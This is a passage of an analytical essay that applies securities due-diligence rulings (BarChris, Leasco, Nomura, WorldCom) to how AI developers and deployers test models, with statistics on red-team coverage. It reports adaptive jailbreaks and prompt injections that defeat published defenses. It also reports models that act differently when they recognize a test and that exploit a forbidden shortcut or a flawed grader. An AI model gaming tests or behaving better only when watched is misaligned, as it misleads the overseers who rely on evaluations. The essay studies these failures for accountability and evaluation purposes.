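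The result was different for Capitol Lanes, an alley that BarChris had counted as a $330,000 sale but was running itself. The alley appeared in BarChris's records under two names, and Berardi never realized they were the same place. But the audit papers mentioned insurance on the alley's contents and money advanced "for operation of alley," which should have led him to ask more. McLean called the question "a rather close one" and decided it against Peat, Marwick because the firm had the burden of proof. In a negligence suit, where the plaintiff has that burden, the firm could have won on the same evidence.

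A red team could similarly distinguish failures that left no trace in its results from those that did. If testers miss an attack that nothing in their results pointed to, they resemble Berardi at Howard Lanes Annex. If the logs contain several strange answers about insulin and nobody looks into them, the case is closer to Capitol Lanes.

### The underwriters who just barely passed

Three years later, another New York federal judge applied the same reasoning to a takeover in *Feit v. Leasco Data Processing Equipment Corporation* (Weinstein, 1971). Leasco offered its own securities to the shareholders of an insurance company, Reliance, in exchange for their shares. It was attracted by Reliance's "surplus surplus," the money that an insurer does not need to keep for its insurance business. Leasco had estimates of this surplus of $80 million, $100 million and $125 million but put none in the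 prospectus. Its directors said they could not reliably estimate it without help from Reliance's president, Roberts, who opposed the takeover.

The three directors on trial lost. They had assumed that the figure could not be calculated, but nobody at Leasco had asked Roberts for it, hired an insurance consultant or attempted a fresh calculation. Roberts had made peace with Leasco on August 1, 1968, more than two weeks before the registration statement took effect, and testified that he could have produced a figure "damn quickly."

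The two banks managing the offer, White, Weld and Lehman Brothers, "just barely" established their defense. They and their lawyer had done much that the BarChris underwriters had not:

- They examined Leasco's audit and an actuary's report on Reliance, and questioned Leasco's main bank closely.
- Their lawyer studied Leasco's minutes, records and major agreements.
- One of the bankers already had considerable experience with surplus surplus.
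- They checked the claim that Roberts would not cooperate against his letters to shareholders and a telegram in which he declined to supply information.

The last of these mattered most, because BarChris's underwriters had also asked about the points that later went wrong but had not compared the answers with the documents.

The banks' defense nearly failed because they never contacted Roberts themselves, and they knew of the August 1 agreement but missed what it implied. Weinstein thought this alone might have made them liable. Their defense succeeded partly because of an August 13 letter in which a lawyer told the SEC that Reliance's officials had declined to provide information. The lawyer was from Leasco's own law firm, so the letter was weak verification for banks that were supposed to "play devil's advocate" toward Leasco.

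Weinstein thought that inside directors, who know the company best, came close to guaranteeing that the prospectus was accurate. An AI developer is more like these directors than like the banks. The Leasco case suggests that a developer should make a serious attempt to measure how often its model misleads people in long conversations before telling customers that nobody can measure it.

### Asking about a model and testing it

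The two cases help to sort the evidence that a deployer might collect before using another company's model.

A safety questionnaire is the easiest evidence to collect. The deployer asks whether the developer has tested the model for advice on self-harm, and the developer ticks "yes." An honest answer may still be of little use, for instance if the developer tested last year's version. Kircher's defense was that he had answered every question truthfully, and that the lawyers were at fault if they hadn't known what to ask. McLean found that he had withheld information, but held that even complete answers would not have given him a defense, since he knew the facts and signed the document anyway. A deployer that does no more than ask the questions can therefore fail to show reasonable care, and so can a developer that does no more than answer them.

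A summary of test results is more specific. It might record ten successes in 1,000 attempts by testers. But the developer has chosen what to count and what to leave out, as BarChris's controller did when he gave Berardi a list of contracts, so a deployer that reads only the summary is still relying on the developer's account.

Logs let the deployer check whether the summary is accurate. They are the developer's own records, but the deployer can still use them, since the minutes and contracts that McLean expected the underwriters to read were also BarChris's own records. Better still, the deployer can send the logged prompts to the model again and compare the results. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so one changed answer proves little, and it is more useful to compare failure rates. The deployer also needs to know whether it is testing the same version of the model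 that the developer tested.

The closest parallel to a replay in the BarChris case is a visit to a building site. Berardi had counted an unfinished alley in Worcester as fully complete, though his own formula, based on BarChris's past profits, implied that it was only 57% complete. Someone who inspected the alley on January 4, 1961 had reported 75%. McLean relied on that inspection to reject both 100% and 57%, and settled on the 78% that BarChris's engineers had estimated. Such direct checks are easier to make on a model than on a whole company, which underwriters can seldom test, because anyone with access to the model can send it prompts.

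### A hardware chain checks a refusal rate

In a hypothetical example, a chain of hardware stores wants to add an assistant to its website, using another company's model. The model's developer claims that it refuses 99% of requests for help making poisonous gas from household products.

1. **Questionnaire.** The chain asks whether the model refuses such requests. The developer answers that it does.
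2. **Summary.** The developer sends a one-page report of 1,000 attempts, of which it graded 990 as refusals.
3. **Logs.** Two employees read 200 of the 990 refusals, chosen at random. In twelve of them, the model first declined and then named the products and the amounts anyway. If the other refusals are similar, about 59 of the 990 were not refusals at all, and the true rate is about 93%.
4. **Replay.** The chain sends 300 of the logged prompts to the version it will use. Twenty-one answers (7%) are dangerous, which matches the corrected figure. It then adds its own instructions, which tell the assistant always to recommend something from the store, and repeats the test. Now 36 answers (12%) are dangerous.

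If the chain had stopped at the questionnaire, it would have done roughly what Ballard did. If it had stopped at the summary, it would have had a precise number but no more reason to trust it. The logs revealed a grading error, and the replay revealed a danger that the developer could not have found, because the chain's own instructions caused it.

Under McLean's approach, it seems the chain should have done the last two checks. Two people can read 200 short answers in an afternoon, and sending 600 prompts costs little. The chain would not have to design a new test, which would be more like the audit that McLean thought unreasonable to require.

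If the developer had instead refused to share its logs, the chain would be in a position similar to that of Leasco's banks, and should keep a written record of the refusal. But the refusal would be a weaker excuse than Roberts's hostility was. Leasco's banks believed that they could not calculate the surplus without Roberts, while the chain could still test the model with its own prompts.

A customer injured by the gas who sued the chain for negligence would still have to prove that a careful retailer would have gone beyond the questionnaire and that doing so would probably have prevented the injury.

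### Judging the judgment

Some lawyers think courts expect too much of underwriters. Lawrence's *In Search of Reasonableness* argues that a court should ask whether the underwriter exercised sound professional judgment, not whether it could have investigated more or differently. One can always imagine another check, and competent professionals with the same information may reasonably disagree about how to use it. Judges also know what went wrong, which makes the missed problem look more obvious than it was. Lawrence cites a ruling that it would be "truly surprising," with hindsight, if nobody could find shortcomings in an underwriter's work, and that being able to "poke holes" in it is not decisive.

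Lawrence would have courts look at the process behind each decision. They would ask whether the underwriter tailored its investigation to the company, assembled a suitable team, got approval from people outside that team and checked again for changes just before the sale. An AI company could ask the same questions about a test. The last question would be especially useful because a developer may keep adjusting a model after the main red-team exercise has ended.

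The warning about hindsight is sound, and McLean largely heeded it. He judged Berardi's audit by what an accountant could have known at the time, and excused him for the cash and for Howard Lanes Annex. But the argument would not have helped the BarChris underwriters, who left the customer contracts unread without first deciding that reading them would be too burdensome. Anyone who insists on a "hard and fast" figure should check what is in it, and that is clear without knowing about the bankruptcy.

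A good process also doesn't guarantee a reasonable investigation. Peat, Marwick had a sound written program, and a manager had reviewed Berardi's audit before the firm signed it. Lawrence relies on an SEC advisory committee's draft, under which people are expected to use due care "in gathering all of the relevant facts" before they make a judgment. On that view, a court can't assess a judgment without asking what facts it rested on, which often means asking about an easy check that nobody made.

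Leahy (2013), in *The Irrepressible Myths of BarChris*, calls the case the seminal decision on the due diligence defense. But in passages that Lawrence quotes, Leahy objects that McLean cited no authority for the idea that a prudent person never trusts anyone. Leahy argues that a prudent investor would probably not investigate a company's statement if there were good, objective reasons to trust it, or if the company had effectively guaranteed it and could probably honor the guarantee.

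The point about guarantees is weaker for AI than for securities. An investor loses money, which a guarantee can replace. If the developer guaranteed its 99% refusal rate to the hardware chain, the guarantee might reimburse the chain after an accident, but it would not protect the customer who breathed the gas. The point about objective reasons applies better to AI. If the chain had replayed the developer's tests on three earlier models and got the same results each time, it could reasonably check the fourth less thoroughly. It should still confirm that the developer tested the fourth model and didn't copy the results from the third, as Grant had copied an old prospectus.

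## How much of a model's behavior the tests cover

The hardware chain could estimate the errors in all 990 refusals from the 200 it read because it had chosen those 200 at random. Red teams usually don't choose their tests at random, and they can test only a tiny part of what a model might do. Whether a court can infer anything about the untested behavior depends on how the red team chose its tests. A federal judge in New York faced the same problem in a case about mortgages.

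### 15,806 home loans

Between 2005 and 2007, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to support the mortgage market, paid more than $2 billion for seven certificates that the investment bank Nomura had put together. Each certificate gave its owner the income from a group of home loans. Nomura told buyers that the lenders had made all the loans "generally in accordance with" their own criteria. After the housing market collapsed, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which had taken charge of both companies, brought sixteen coordinated suits against banks. Fifteen settled, for more than $20 billion in total. The suit against Nomura and RBS, which had underwritten four of the certificates, went to trial. The banks lost, and in 2017 the Second Circuit upheld an order requiring them to refund about $806 million in exchange for the certificates.

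Cote (2014) explained in *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc* why the banks could not take a due diligence or reasonable care defense to trial. Nomura's most basic fault was how it had sampled the loans.

The seven groups contained 15,806 loans. Nomura had bought almost all of them from lenders as part of 194 pools, and it inspected loan files before paying for each pool. In most of the small pools it compared every loan with the lender's criteria, but in 30 of the large ones it checked only a sample, ranging from just over 20% of the pool to 50%. Those 30 pools supplied 82% of the loans behind the certificates. Nomura had checked nearly 40% of the loans it later sold.

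Nomura picked the samples for apparent risk. A program from the rating agency Standard & Poor's chose about 90% of each sample by looking for the loans with the greatest credit risk, and Nomura's staff added others that worried them, such as loans to people with heavy debts. Nomura described a third of its sampling as random in a presentation that RBS later received, but Cote found no evidence of random sampling in any of the 30 pools.

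Nomura's traders, not the staff who checked the loans, set the size of each sample. For 15 of the 30 pools, the traders agreed with the lender to limit the sample. They had promised one lender, OwnIt, that Nomura would inspect only 25% of a pool that later supplied nearly half of the loans behind one certificate.

Weeks or months after the checks, the traders took loans out of the pools and formed new groups for the certificates. They mixed checked and unchecked loans and selected them by features such as the borrower's credit score and the region. Nobody at Nomura asked whether the earlier results still applied to the new groups.

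### Why the regrouping mattered

Nomura argued that it had reviewed a large share of the loans and rejected many bad ones, so it seemed reasonable to trust the rest. Cote conceded that this argument had "a certain intuitive appeal," but replied that the traders' choices might have concentrated the remaining bad loans in a few groups. This "broke the link" between the samples and what Nomura told buyers about each group.

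Suppose a pool of 1,000 loans contains 100 bad ones. The bank checks 250, finds 25 bad ones and sends them back. Of the 750 unchecked loans, 75 are bad, which is still 10%. A trader then picks 300 of those 750, all from one region where a careless broker worked, and happens to pick all 75 bad ones. A quarter of those 300 loans are bad, although the 10% figure for the pool was correct. A larger sample would not fix this unless someone also asked how the trader chose the loans.

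Nomura had a better argument for two of the certificates, because one certificate's loans came from a single pool and the other's came from only two. But Nomura had checked fewer than 25% of the loans in those pools and then picked about half of each pool for the certificates, again not at random.

RBS drew its own samples for two of the certificates, partly at random. For one, it asked Nomura for 250 loan files. Nomura reported that it did not have images of them all, and RBS reviewed the 102 it received. Cote wrote that RBS did not seem to have considered that the missing files might include those of the most troubled loans. For the other certificate, a member of RBS's credit staff called the loans "crap" and wanted to check 25% of them, but RBS checked only 6%.

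Cote accepted that reviewing an appropriate sample of loan files, rather than every file, can be enough, and left open whether the sample must be random. She faulted Nomura for putting loans with a final failing grade into the certificates and for taking no action after a critical audit. She gave little weight to its claim that it had met industry standards. As a guide, she cited a later SEC rule that requires issuers of such certificates to review the underlying loans. The SEC set no minimum sample size, but issuers that rely on a sample must disclose its size and how they chose it. An AI developer could easily publish both facts about its red-team attempts.

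### Known risks, short deadlines and missing results

A method that predicts one kind of failure can miss another. It makes sense for a red team to start with attacks that worked last year, much as Nomura started with the loans that looked riskiest. In 2006, an RBS employee complained that the bank targeted borrowers with low credit scores even though those loans "are not where we find all the fraud." A red team that ranks requests by how violent they sound could likewise miss a polite question about insulin.

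Limits on testers resemble the caps that Nomura's traders accepted. A product manager may give the team five days, or a contract may allow outside testers 2,000 prompts and no access to the tools that customers will use. Every test budget is limited, and Hand's formula counts the cost of precautions. A court would probably want to know who set the limit and why. Nomura's traders agreed to their caps before seeing any results, and they wanted the lenders to keep selling to them.

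Red teams also lose results, for example when test conversations crash. Suppose a team plans 250 long conversations and 148 crash. If crashes are most common in the longest conversations, and the model's safeguards are weakest there, the remaining 102 will make the model look safer than it is. The team should at least report the 148 crashes and check whether they have something in common.

### The version tested and the version released

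Nomura tested loans in one grouping and sold them in another. A developer can make a similar mistake by testing one version of a model and releasing another, because a model keeps changing until its release, and often afterwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes snapshots taken during training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Unless it specifies otherwise, Anthropic reports results for the final snapshots, and it notes which of the two products it tested. It also had outside evaluators test different iterations, with or without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

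With labels like these, a court can work out whether a mismatch between the tested system and the one in use helps or hurts the developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers tests of the model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production. If the unprotected model resists an attack, the protected product should normally resist it too. But a developer that tests its model behind a filter learns little about how the model will behave for a customer who uses it without one.

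Test results can depend as much on the setting as on the model's version. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model will read. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Publishing only the coding result would have been accurate but very incomplete for a customer who wanted the model to operate a web browser.

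A product may contain more than one model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), users who ask Fable 5 about certain topics get an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Safeguards can also change quickly. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against helping to develop advanced AI models, which Anthropic replaced with visible ones within 48 hours of complaints. A record of how Fable 5 handled those requests on its first day would have been out of date by the end of the week.

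With little extra work, a developer can often connect its older test results to the version it is about to release by repeating a few hundred of the earlier attempts, chosen at random, on that version. If the failure rate is about the same, the older results keep most of their value. This is the equivalent of the follow-up review that Berardi was supposed to carry out at BarChris.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

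Suppose a developer draws requests at random from those that users will make, tests each one independently and finds no failures. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For small *p*, the expression is close to *e* to the power −*np*, and *e* to the power −3 is about 5%, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

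If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The true rate could be zero, but the developer can't rule out 0.1% with 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure.

This uncertainty hurts whichever party has the burden of proof. A plaintiff suing for negligence can't use the bound as evidence that the model fails once in a thousand uses, and a developer that had to prove its model fails less often than that couldn't do so with these trials alone. The 95% level is a statisticians' convention, much stricter than the usual civil standard of more likely than not. At a 50% confidence level, the same trials give a bound of about 0.02%.

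### Why red-team attempts are different

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are random and independent, and red-team attempts are usually neither. Testers choose requests because they expect the model to fail. In the painkiller test, five of 500 hostile attempts (1%) succeeded, but this doesn't establish the rate among ordinary patients. That rate was probably lower, though it could have been higher if real patients described their pain in ways that no tester had thought of.

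Many attempts are also near copies of each other. Suppose 3,000 attempts consist of 30 scripts with 100 small variations of each. If the model resists one variation, it will probably resist most of the other 99, so they add little information. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of variations per script and *r* is the correlation between their results. If *r* is 0.5, the 3,000 attempts are worth about 59 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 5%. A developer that reports only the total number of attempts can therefore make its testing look far more thorough than it was.

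Grading errors raise the bound further. If graders notice only 80% of dangerous answers, 3,000 independent trials with no recorded failures are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 0.125%.

Real use is the best source of random trials. Before release, a developer can sample conversations with an earlier version of the model, if its users' privacy terms allow this. After release, it can sample conversations with the new version. The 30-day review that the head of product ordered for the health chatbot could have produced this kind of evidence if staff had picked the conversations at random.

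### When the hardest cases are enough

If a bridge holds a forty-ton truck, an engineer can safely infer that it will hold a bicycle, because weight is what matters and the truck is heavier. Nomura wanted the court to reason the same way about its loans. It argued that because it had checked the riskiest loans and rejected the bad ones, the others should have been better.

Cote saw two weaknesses in this. The Standard & Poor's program looked for loans that were likely to default early, which may not be the same loans as those in which the lender had ignored its own criteria. More important, Nomura had rejected about 15% of the loans it sampled, so after looking at the 100 riskiest loans in a pool, it could not know whether the next 100 were almost as bad. At best, it could hope that the pool as a whole was no worse than the sample.

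A later calculation by Nomura's side, using that hopeful assumption, implied that 1,698 of the 9,628 unchecked loans might be defective. Cote added 580 loans that Nomura had included despite bad results from its own checks, for a total of 2,278, or one in seven of all the loans behind the certificates.

Passing the hardest cases supports a conclusion about easier ones if the testers have ranked the cases by how likely they are to produce the failure in question. Suppose the health chatbot's developer ranks 100,000 medical requests by how likely they are to draw a dangerous answer, tests 3,000 chosen at random from the riskiest 10,000, and finds no failures. The failure rate among those 10,000 is then at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence, and if the ranking is right, the rate among the other 90,000 is no higher.

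A developer that ranks requests by how hard they are for the model to handle safely should also test a random sample of the ones it ranked as easy. The ranking may be wrong, because a model can resist an elaborate trick and then give the same dangerous answer to a simple question in Portuguese.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

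1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an older Anthropic model's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The table compares the measured success rates for more attempts with the rates the formula predicts.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Predicted by the formula |
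|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for a hundred, probably because the model was much weaker in some situations than in others. For instance, if each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the situations and no chance in the rest, the success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, very close to what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures might fit as well. Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern when operating a graphical interface. Single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time, so the formula predicts near-certain success after 200 attempts, but VentureBeat reports 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

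A developer that published only the single-attempt rate of 4.7% would understate what a persistent attacker can do, while a plaintiff's expert who put that rate into the formula would overstate the danger. Better evidence is a rate measured over as many attempts as a real attacker could afford, which may be hundreds if each costs a few cents. These rates also go out of date as new models come out. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection.

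### Attackers who adapt

Attackers are more dangerous when they improve an attack than when they repeat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 published defenses against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. Most of the defenses' inventors had reported attack success rates close to zero, but they had generally tested against a fixed list of known attacks or against automated attacks that weren't adapted to the defense.

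The researchers instead used attackers that learned from each failure and tried again. Some were programs with plenty of computing power, and others were people, including more than 500 who entered an online competition. For each defense, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. They checked the successes by hand because automatic graders make mistakes.

Adaptive attacks got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. Two defenses that add instructions to the model's prompt let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For a defense that relies on extra training, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters failed 71% of the time. In a selected group of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded in 69%, and the human competitors collectively succeeded in all.

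This was a deliberately severe test. The attackers had far more time and computing power than most users, and the results don't show how often anyone breaks these defenses. Nasr and colleagues think filters are useful against unskilled attackers. A good result against a fixed list of attacks is therefore some evidence about casual misuse, but very little about a determined attacker. The researchers also point out that even a strong test can't prove that a defense works, only that a serious attempt to break it failed.

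The study shows a weakness in the March 3 page. After the engineers added their filter, the testers repeated their 500 attempts, and the success rate fell from 8% to 1%. But the engineers had seen those attempts and may have built the filter to stop them. Five hundred new attempts by people who knew about the filter would have tested it much better.

The study may also affect what counts as reasonable care. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write it. Choi's reasonably prudent modeler does not have to adopt cutting-edge research that few people use, but the warning against relying on fixed lists is older than this study, and the leading companies plainly know about it. In 2026, a large developer would struggle to argue that a fixed list was all anyone could expect, at least for a model that could do serious harm. A small clinic adapting someone else's chatbot could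 make that argument more easily.

Newer models resist fixed attacks much better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, making hundreds of thousands of automated attempts and judging every apparent success a second time. Fixed attacks succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts against each model. Nearly all the confirmed successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's refusals, usually after one or two revisions. A developer that tested these models only with fixed attacks would have missed most of the failures, however many attempts it made.

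### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal activity in test conversations, and a judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test. In 43% of the conversations, the judge gave a score indicating that this awareness had shaped a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

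These percentages don't show whether detecting a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema complains that Anthropic gave readers little or no estimate of either. If the model was more careful because it detected a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is.

A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less often when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so peralice calls the results very tentative. But they fit with another observation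 in the post, that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the artificial traps peralice's group had built, yet did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader.

More testing of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. If a model recognizes all of a million tests as tests, the results may reveal nothing about how it behaves when it doesn't recognize one. The 3/*n* bound would still be three in a million, but it would apply only to behavior in tests the model recognizes.

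Developers can reduce the problem by building tests out of real conversations, running each test with and without clues that it is a test, and comparing the results with a sample of actual use. The developer of a simple chatbot may not need to do all this. Anthropic would have more trouble explaining why it skipped a step, because its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

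### Claims that a record can support

A developer's lawyer should match each claim about coverage to the kind of testing that supports it. The example claims below are about the health chatbot and run from weakest to strongest.

1. **"We made these 500 attempts on version 4, and five succeeded."** The logs, the grades and the version number are enough to support this. It is a claim about the past and implies nothing about other attempts.
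2. **"Version 4 resists the attacks that were widely known in March."** The record also needs a dated list of those attacks, an explanation of how the team compiled it, and results for the version that patients actually used.
3. **"Skilled attackers who knew about our filter spent three weeks trying to get a dangerous dose and failed."** The record must show who they were, what access they had, how often they could try and why they stopped. This is good evidence of care, and it bears on whether a later attack was foreseeable. It does not yield a failure rate.
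4. **"The model gives a dangerous dose in fewer than 0.1% of the riskiest requests, and other requests are safer."** This requires a random sample of the riskiest requests, and a check that the ranking holds for the rest.
5. **"The model gives a dangerous dose in fewer than 0.1% of real conversations about painkillers."** This requires a large random sample of real conversations with the released version, and graders whose own error rate the developer has measured. Because these are real conversations, the sample includes whatever attacks users were making at the time, and the model had no test to recognize.

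A developer can't support the fifth claim on the day it releases a new kind of product, because nobody has used the product yet. It could first release the product to a few thousand people and sample their conversations, which would work for a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations. But some harms could kill many people even if they happened only once in ten million conversations, and the developer would need about 30 million conversations without such a harm to show that the rate was no higher. For harms of that kind, the third claim may be the strongest that a developer can honestly make before release.

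## When a company may rely on tests done by others

If skilled attackers try for three weeks to make a health chatbot recommend a dangerous dose and fail, a jury will want to know who employed them. Developers now often bring in outsiders to run or check their tests, and many deployers lack the staff and access to do much testing. Both would like to rely on someone else's report without doing more. Securities law lets banks do that with some accountants' reports but not others, and Judge Cote explained the difference in *WorldCom*.

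### WorldCom's accounts

In May 2000 and May 2001, groups of banks sold bonds for WorldCom, then the world's second-largest telecommunications company. About half of WorldCom's expenses were "line costs," the fees it paid other telephone companies to carry its customers' traffic. It reported these costs as a share of revenue, and a lower share made the company look better.

On April 20, 2001, one of WorldCom's accounting directors told staff to cut the first quarter's line costs by $771 million and record it as "prepaid capacity," as though the company had bought an asset. WorldCom published the false results six days later and sold the second set of bonds in May. When it corrected its accounts, its net equity fell from about $50 billion to a deficit of about $20 billion.

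The bondholders sued the banks under Sections 11 and 12(a)(2). The banks replied that WorldCom's managers had hidden the fraud from almost everyone, including the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen. They asked Cote to rule without a trial that they had been entitled to rely on Andersen's audits of the annual accounts and on its comfort letters, which gave the banks, as underwriters, limited assurance about the unaudited quarterly figures.

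### Three conditions for an expert's opinion

Both requests depended on the lighter standard for expertised portions, which does not require a bank to investigate. Cote held that an accountant's opinion qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. It appears in the registration statement.
2. It is an audit opinion.
3. The accountant has consented to its inclusion.

Andersen's opinions on the annual accounts qualified, but its comfort letters did not. In an audit, accountants test the figures against evidence such as bank confirmations and contracts, then give a positive opinion that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. For a comfort letter on quarterly figures, they mostly question managers and look for odd movements in the numbers. They then write that nothing came to their attention to suggest the figures needed correcting, which accountants call negative assurance. Berardi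 spent his 20½ hours at BarChris on roughly this kind of work.

The condition about consent matters in practice because investors can sue an accountant who consents under Section 11 if the audited figures are wrong. An SEC rule exempts accountants from that liability when they only review quarterly figures. If the banks could have relied on the review without checking anything, investors could not have held any outsider liable for those figures.

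A comfort letter is still evidence that a bank did some checking. But the banks had to prove that they had reasonably investigated the quarterly figures, and the plaintiffs said the banks had barely done so. The plaintiffs pointed to an internal WorldCom budget dated March 20, 2001, which projected line costs of $4.65 billion for the first quarter, while WorldCom reported $4.1 billion. A bank that had asked for the budget and compared it with the reported figure would have seen a gap of about half a billion dollars.

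The letter for the 2001 bonds was also weaker than the one for 2000, because it lacked Andersen's earlier assurance about whether the quarterly figures followed accounting rules. Bankers noticed the omission and did not press Andersen for the assurance. That is hard to defend, because they could have asked why it was missing in one telephone call.

### Red flags and deadlines

Even a proper audit stops protecting a bank once the bank has reason to doubt the audited figures. Cote held that underwriters may not rely blindly on audited accounts when there are red flags. Under that ruling, information counts as a red flag if it would make a prudent person lose confidence in the figures, even if it doesn't point to accounting fraud or a bad audit.

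The plaintiffs' main example was that WorldCom had publicly reported much lower line costs, as a share of revenue, than its competitors AT&T and Sprint. The banks could answer that a well-run company has lower costs, but Cote left a jury to decide whether the difference should have worried them. The plaintiffs also cited the finances of the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, who had a strong personal reason to keep the share price up because he had borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares. A bank memo of April 26, 2001, the day WorldCom published the false results, put those debts at $315 million.

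The banks argued that any judgment of their work should take into account their years of familiarity with WorldCom, not only what they did for each sale. The argument has some merit, since people who know a company well can check it faster. That familiarity could also hurt their case, because several of the banks had downgraded WorldCom as a credit risk in their own files early in 2001. No jury weighed these points, because Citigroup's companies had already settled for $2.575 billion and the other banks settled before a verdict.

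Deadlines were no excuse either, because the SEC, as Cote recounts, refused to consider competitive timing and pressure in judging whether an underwriter's investigation was reasonable. A large company can register its securities once and then sell them in batches whenever the market looks good, which may leave underwriters a few days to investigate. Banks complained that they could not investigate thoroughly in that time, particularly when a competitor was willing to sign at once.

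An AI company could face the same two problems. If an outside laboratory reports that testers never broke a model's safeguards, while comparable models fail 5% of the time under the same attacks, the result may be real, but a deployer should ask how the laboratory graded the answers before relying on it. A clinic whose own staff have seen three dangerous answers in a week can't rely on the laboratory's report until somebody explains those answers. And if a developer gives its outside testers only four days because a rival is about to release a model, the SEC's position suggests that the rival's plans should not count in the developer's favor. A negligence jury could disagree, since the SEC's view does not bind it.

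### RBS and Nomura's results

The banks in *WorldCom* had at least relied on an accounting firm, while RBS in *Nomura* relied on the company whose certificates it was selling. RBS did no independent review for two of its four certificates. The head of RBS's diligence team wrote of Nomura's checks, "We signed off on their results."

Those results met none of the three conditions, because Nomura was not an independent expert, wanted the sale to go ahead, and had not audited anything. RBS's signature added nothing that a court could credit. RBS would have been in a better position if it had studied how Nomura chose its samples, because it could have seen that the traders had regrouped the loans after the checks. Reviewing someone else's method takes much less time than repeating the work, and may be enough when the method is good.

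A deployer often does what RBS did. It receives the developer's safety summary, a manager initials it, and the summary goes into a file marked "vendor assessment." That file would show only that the deployer received the summary. The manager could at least ask which version the developer tested, who graded the answers, and whether anyone outside the developer's company had looked at the logs.

### Choosing and paying the tester

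A tester can be independent in some ways but not others. A court would want to know who chose and paid the tester, what the tester could see, who set the questions, who controlled the report, and what the tester stood to lose by being wrong. The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late 2026 are the most ambitious so far and differ on nearly all of these points.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, received access to the company similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

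Both companies chose their testers. That alone would not disqualify an auditor, because companies choose and pay their auditors too. But a listed company must have an auditor, whereas a developer can decide whom to leave out. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, although a company could also use them to keep out a known critic.

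Financial ties between testers and AI companies are less of a problem than one might expect. METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot, and OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Goodfire may be a different case. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

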